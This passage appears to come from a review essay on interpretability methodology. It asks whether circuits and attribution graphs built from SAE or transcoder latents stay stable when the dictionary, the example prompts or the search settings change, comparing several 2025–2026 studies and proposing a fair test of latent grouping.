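Changing the prompt also changes the graph, even with the same transcoders. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which latents feed a linear probe for a concept such as toxicity. Across 100 prompts per concept, the graphs differed at the periphery but shared a core. The latents that best predicted the probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random latent. The paper suggests that this core may be "canonical", but a core that recurs across prompts in one dictionary could still be missing from another. To isolate the effect of the seed, researchers would have to keep the prompt, the target word and the pruning rule fixed and change only the transcoders.

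### Parts, intermediate quantities and locations

A circuit claim can be about the model's parts, for example that two particular latents are the components that produce "Montpelier". Such a claim depends entirely on the dictionary. If a retrained transcoder has no counterparts for those latents, it gives a different list of parts, and the researcher needs another reason to prefer the first list.

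A claim about an intermediate quantity is less specific. The model might compute "Vermont" on the way to "Montpelier" whether a dictionary represents Vermont with one latent or ten. Researchers can test such a claim without naming particular latents in advance. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a study in which Hanna and Ameisen tested whether language models plan rhyming words ahead. They required evidence that a representation predicted the word before the model wrote it and causally affected the word.

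A graph may fail to show the quantity even though the quantity doesn't depend on the dictionary. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) compares a transcoder graph for the Burlington prompt with one built from the model's own neurons. Only the transcoder graph has a Vermont group. Since both graphs describe the same model, either the neuron graph omits a real step or the transcoder graph includes a step the model doesn't take. Comparing the graphs can't show which is true, but intervening on the original model could.

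A claim that information passes through a certain layer and token position doesn't have to change with the dictionary, because the architecture fixes both. Researchers can test the claim by activation patching. They run the model on a prompt about a city in another state, copy the activation at that location into the Burlington run, and check whether the answer changes. This shows where the information is but not what form it takes, so it gives less insight than a graph.

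### Circuits that vary although their parts are fixed

A circuit can be unstable even when its possible parts come from the model's architecture rather than a learned dictionary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this instability for GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in either.

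Resampling the example prompts 100 times and searching for the circuit again each time gave an average overlap index of 0.56. At that value, two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Using new datasets or paraphrasing the prompts gave an average of about 0.8.

Changing the settings of the search could have a much larger effect. For a task about comparing years, a circuit with 10 connections shared only three with a reference circuit of 28, which gives an index of 0.086. In circuits this small, a few borderline connections can change the index substantially. Méloux and colleagues also caution that instability doesn't prove no unique circuit exists, since some of it may come from limited data or approximation error. These results are still a useful comparison for seed experiments. If researchers changed both the examples and the dictionary and found an index of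 0.56, they couldn't attribute the disagreement to the dictionary.

One remedy is to keep only the parts that survive many searches. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeat the search on random subsets of the examples and count how often it selects each component. If each example has probability $p$ of being left out, and more than a share $\tau$ of searches agree on a component, the decision provably stays the same after up to

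$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, at a stated level of confidence. With $p=0.9$ and $\tau=0.95$, $r$ is 5. The method can't simply vote across retrained dictionaries in the same way, because researchers would first have to match the latents, which is the step that often fails.

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) builds circuits from SAE latents but holds the SAEs fixed. It connects latents in different layers if both are active on the same text and their decoder directions are somewhat similar. It keeps the connections that are more common in examples of a behaviour, such as toxic text, than in contrasting examples. Then it averages the decoder directions at each layer to make a steering vector.

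When the examples for Gemma 2 2B were resampled, the connections had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The steering vectors were more stable, with average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. The seeds in this experiment affected the choice of examples but not the dictionaries.

Saadatinia and colleagues attribute the vectors' stability to averaging, which makes the exact connections less important. A calculation supports this for sycophancy but not for toxicity. If two sets of perpendicular directions, equal in size, share a fraction $s$ of their members, their averages have a cosine similarity of $s$. For toxicity, the overlap in latents implies that about 93% were shared, so the similarity of 0.90 is no higher than the shared latents alone would give. For sycophancy, about 77% were shared but the similarity was 0.97,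 so the latents that changed must have pointed in similar directions to their replacements.

The steering vectors are also unstable under some changes of examples. When Saadatinia and colleagues drew a new set of contrasting prompts for sycophancy from the same source, the similarity fell to 0.45 and the reduction in sycophancy fell from 0.070 to 0.014.

### Circuits under another dictionary

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, retrained the dictionary, though for small networks that solve physics equations and not for language models. They trained three networks for each of six equations, and three SAEs per network. The dictionaries hardly agreed. Paired latents had an average similarity of 0.35, while a random direction's nearest match among 512 others in this space would average about 0.27.

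Patil and colleagues also removed individual latents and measured how concentrated the effect was in space and time. On average, 80% of a latent's effect fell within 32% of the region, compared with 59% for principal components. They conclude that these localised causal effects are properties of the network and not of any one SAE.

The experiment doesn't test whether the causal effects survive a new SAE seed, because it takes latents from only the first of each network's three SAEs. The paper does report how stable the effects are across networks. It gives a spread below 0.05 for four equations, but the table it cites lists spreads from 0.11 to 0.33, perhaps because the table also includes differences between physical concepts. By the formula in the paper's methods, the selected latents also had less concentrated effects than matched controls for four of the six equations, although the paper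 presents those numbers as showing the opposite.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) comes closest to the test needed for circuit claims. It compares attribution graphs between SAEs trained from different seeds on the same two layers. Pairing latents one-to-one reconstructed little of the other graph (a score of 0.22). When each latent could map to a sparse combination of latents in the other dictionary, the score rose to 0.57. These combinations beat random ones of the same sparsity for every pair of SAEs.

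Much of the failure to transfer depended on latents near the cutoff. Masking the second graph, which leaves some latents out, lowered the score by 0.38. Restoring the 10% of those latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that loss, while restoring a random 10% recovered only 11%. Results were similar for two SAEs that differed only in the order of their training data. Small differences in activation can determine which latents appear in a graph, even when two dictionaries share much of their structure.

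Replacing transcoder latents with neurons changes the dictionary more drastically. Shabalin and Piotrowski built both kinds of graph for the same models and found "a striking degree of overlap". Many transcoder nodes matched a neuron node that had similar connections, affected the output similarly and activated most strongly on similar text. In the last third of the layers, neuron-matched latents made up at least 40% of the nodes for all but one of the transcoders tested. In early layers the share was at most a third, and it fell further with stricter pruning.

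The overlap is probably far from complete even in late layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski estimate that when a latent matches a neuron, that neuron has about a 50% chance of appearing in the neuron graph, at least for very sparse transcoders. In Gemma 3 4B, 56–61% of late-layer nodes match a neuron. If both figures applied to the same graphs, about 30% of late-layer nodes would have their matching neuron in the neuron graph.

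A case study on arithmetic gives better evidence that the same explanation can hold when the units change. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found latents matching these neurons in three public transcoders. Removing the contribution of those latents lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, while other latents that write to the same subspace had no strong effect. The result supports claims about both the circuit's parts and the quantity the model computes, but only for a circuit that the neurons already described well.

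The studies differ in whether they changed the dictionary at all:

| Source | What changed | New dictionary? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Examples or search settings | None used | Average overlap of connections 0.56–0.80 with new examples, as low as 0.07 with new settings |
| Saadatinia and colleagues | Examples | No | Overlap of connections 0.58–0.77, similarity of steering vectors 0.90–0.97 |
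| Patil and colleagues | SAE seed for directions, network seed for causal effects | Only for directions | Directions barely recur, causal effects untested across SAE seeds |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | SAE seed | Yes | Graph score 0.22 with single latents, 0.57 with combinations |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Neurons instead of transcoder latents | Yes, but not a retrained one | Many matching nodes in late layers |

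No published study appears to have rebuilt a language model's attribution graph with retrained transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski had most of what this would require, but they used their pairs of retrained transcoders to count recurring latents, not to compare graphs.

### Whether grouping makes the exact latents unimportant

A defender of attribution graphs can reply that the explanation uses groups of latents, not individual ones. If one dictionary has three latents for Vermont and another has five different ones, the graphs built from them can both have a Vermont group between Burlington and Montpelier. An intervention then tests the group as a whole.

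Grouping latents can remove the dependence on the dictionary, but only if the group is complete. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane and their rotated copies, each original direction is the sum of its two rotated neighbours, so a group with both neighbours has the same effect as the original latent. If the researcher leaves one out, the other gives only half the effect along the original direction, plus an unwanted effect at right angles to it.

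The rise from 0.22 to 0.57 in the SAE graphs partly supports the defence, since combinations of latents transfer much better than single latents. But an algorithm fitted those combinations to the data, rather than a person choosing them by reading labels, and they still leave a good part of the graph unexplained.

Grouping also adds a choice by the analyst. In the vision-language study, human experts derived the final circuit from the graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* automates the grouping, and on 100 questions about capitals its procedure grouped 60.2% of transcoder latents but only 21.6% of neurons. The researchers used about 150 neurons per graph to get similar numbers of grouped nodes (32 for neurons and 27 for transcoders). About 18 latents in an average transcoder graph were ungrouped. An explanation that mentions only the groups omits these latents, even though pruning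 kept them.

Labels make it easier to bias how latents are grouped. Someone who expects to find Vermont can put a latent for New England or maple syrup in the Vermont group in one dictionary and leave a similar latent out in another. Automating the grouping makes it repeatable, but someone still has to choose how similar two latents must be and how many groups to form.

An intervention can show that a group matters without showing that the dictionary was needed to find it. Saadatinia and colleagues tested this by replacing their trained SAEs with random projections. On Gemma 2 2B, the random version still reduced toxicity by 0.062, compared with 0.075 for the full method. It gave no usable result for sycophancy on Gemma or for either behaviour on Llama 3.1 8B. The trained dictionary therefore mattered in three of the four cases, but for toxicity on Gemma, a successful intervention would have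 been weak evidence for the dictionary's latents.

To test the defence fairly, researchers would fix the grouping rule before retraining the transcoders, then apply it across several seeds and widths. Whoever forms the groups shouldn't know the expected answer. The researchers could then intervene on the original model with each version of the Vermont group, at matched strength, and compare the results with those from random groups of similar size. If nearly every dictionary yields a group that changes the answer to the right capital, the claim that the model computes the state survives, even if no single latent recurs. The claim that particular latents are the model's parts would still need separate evidence.
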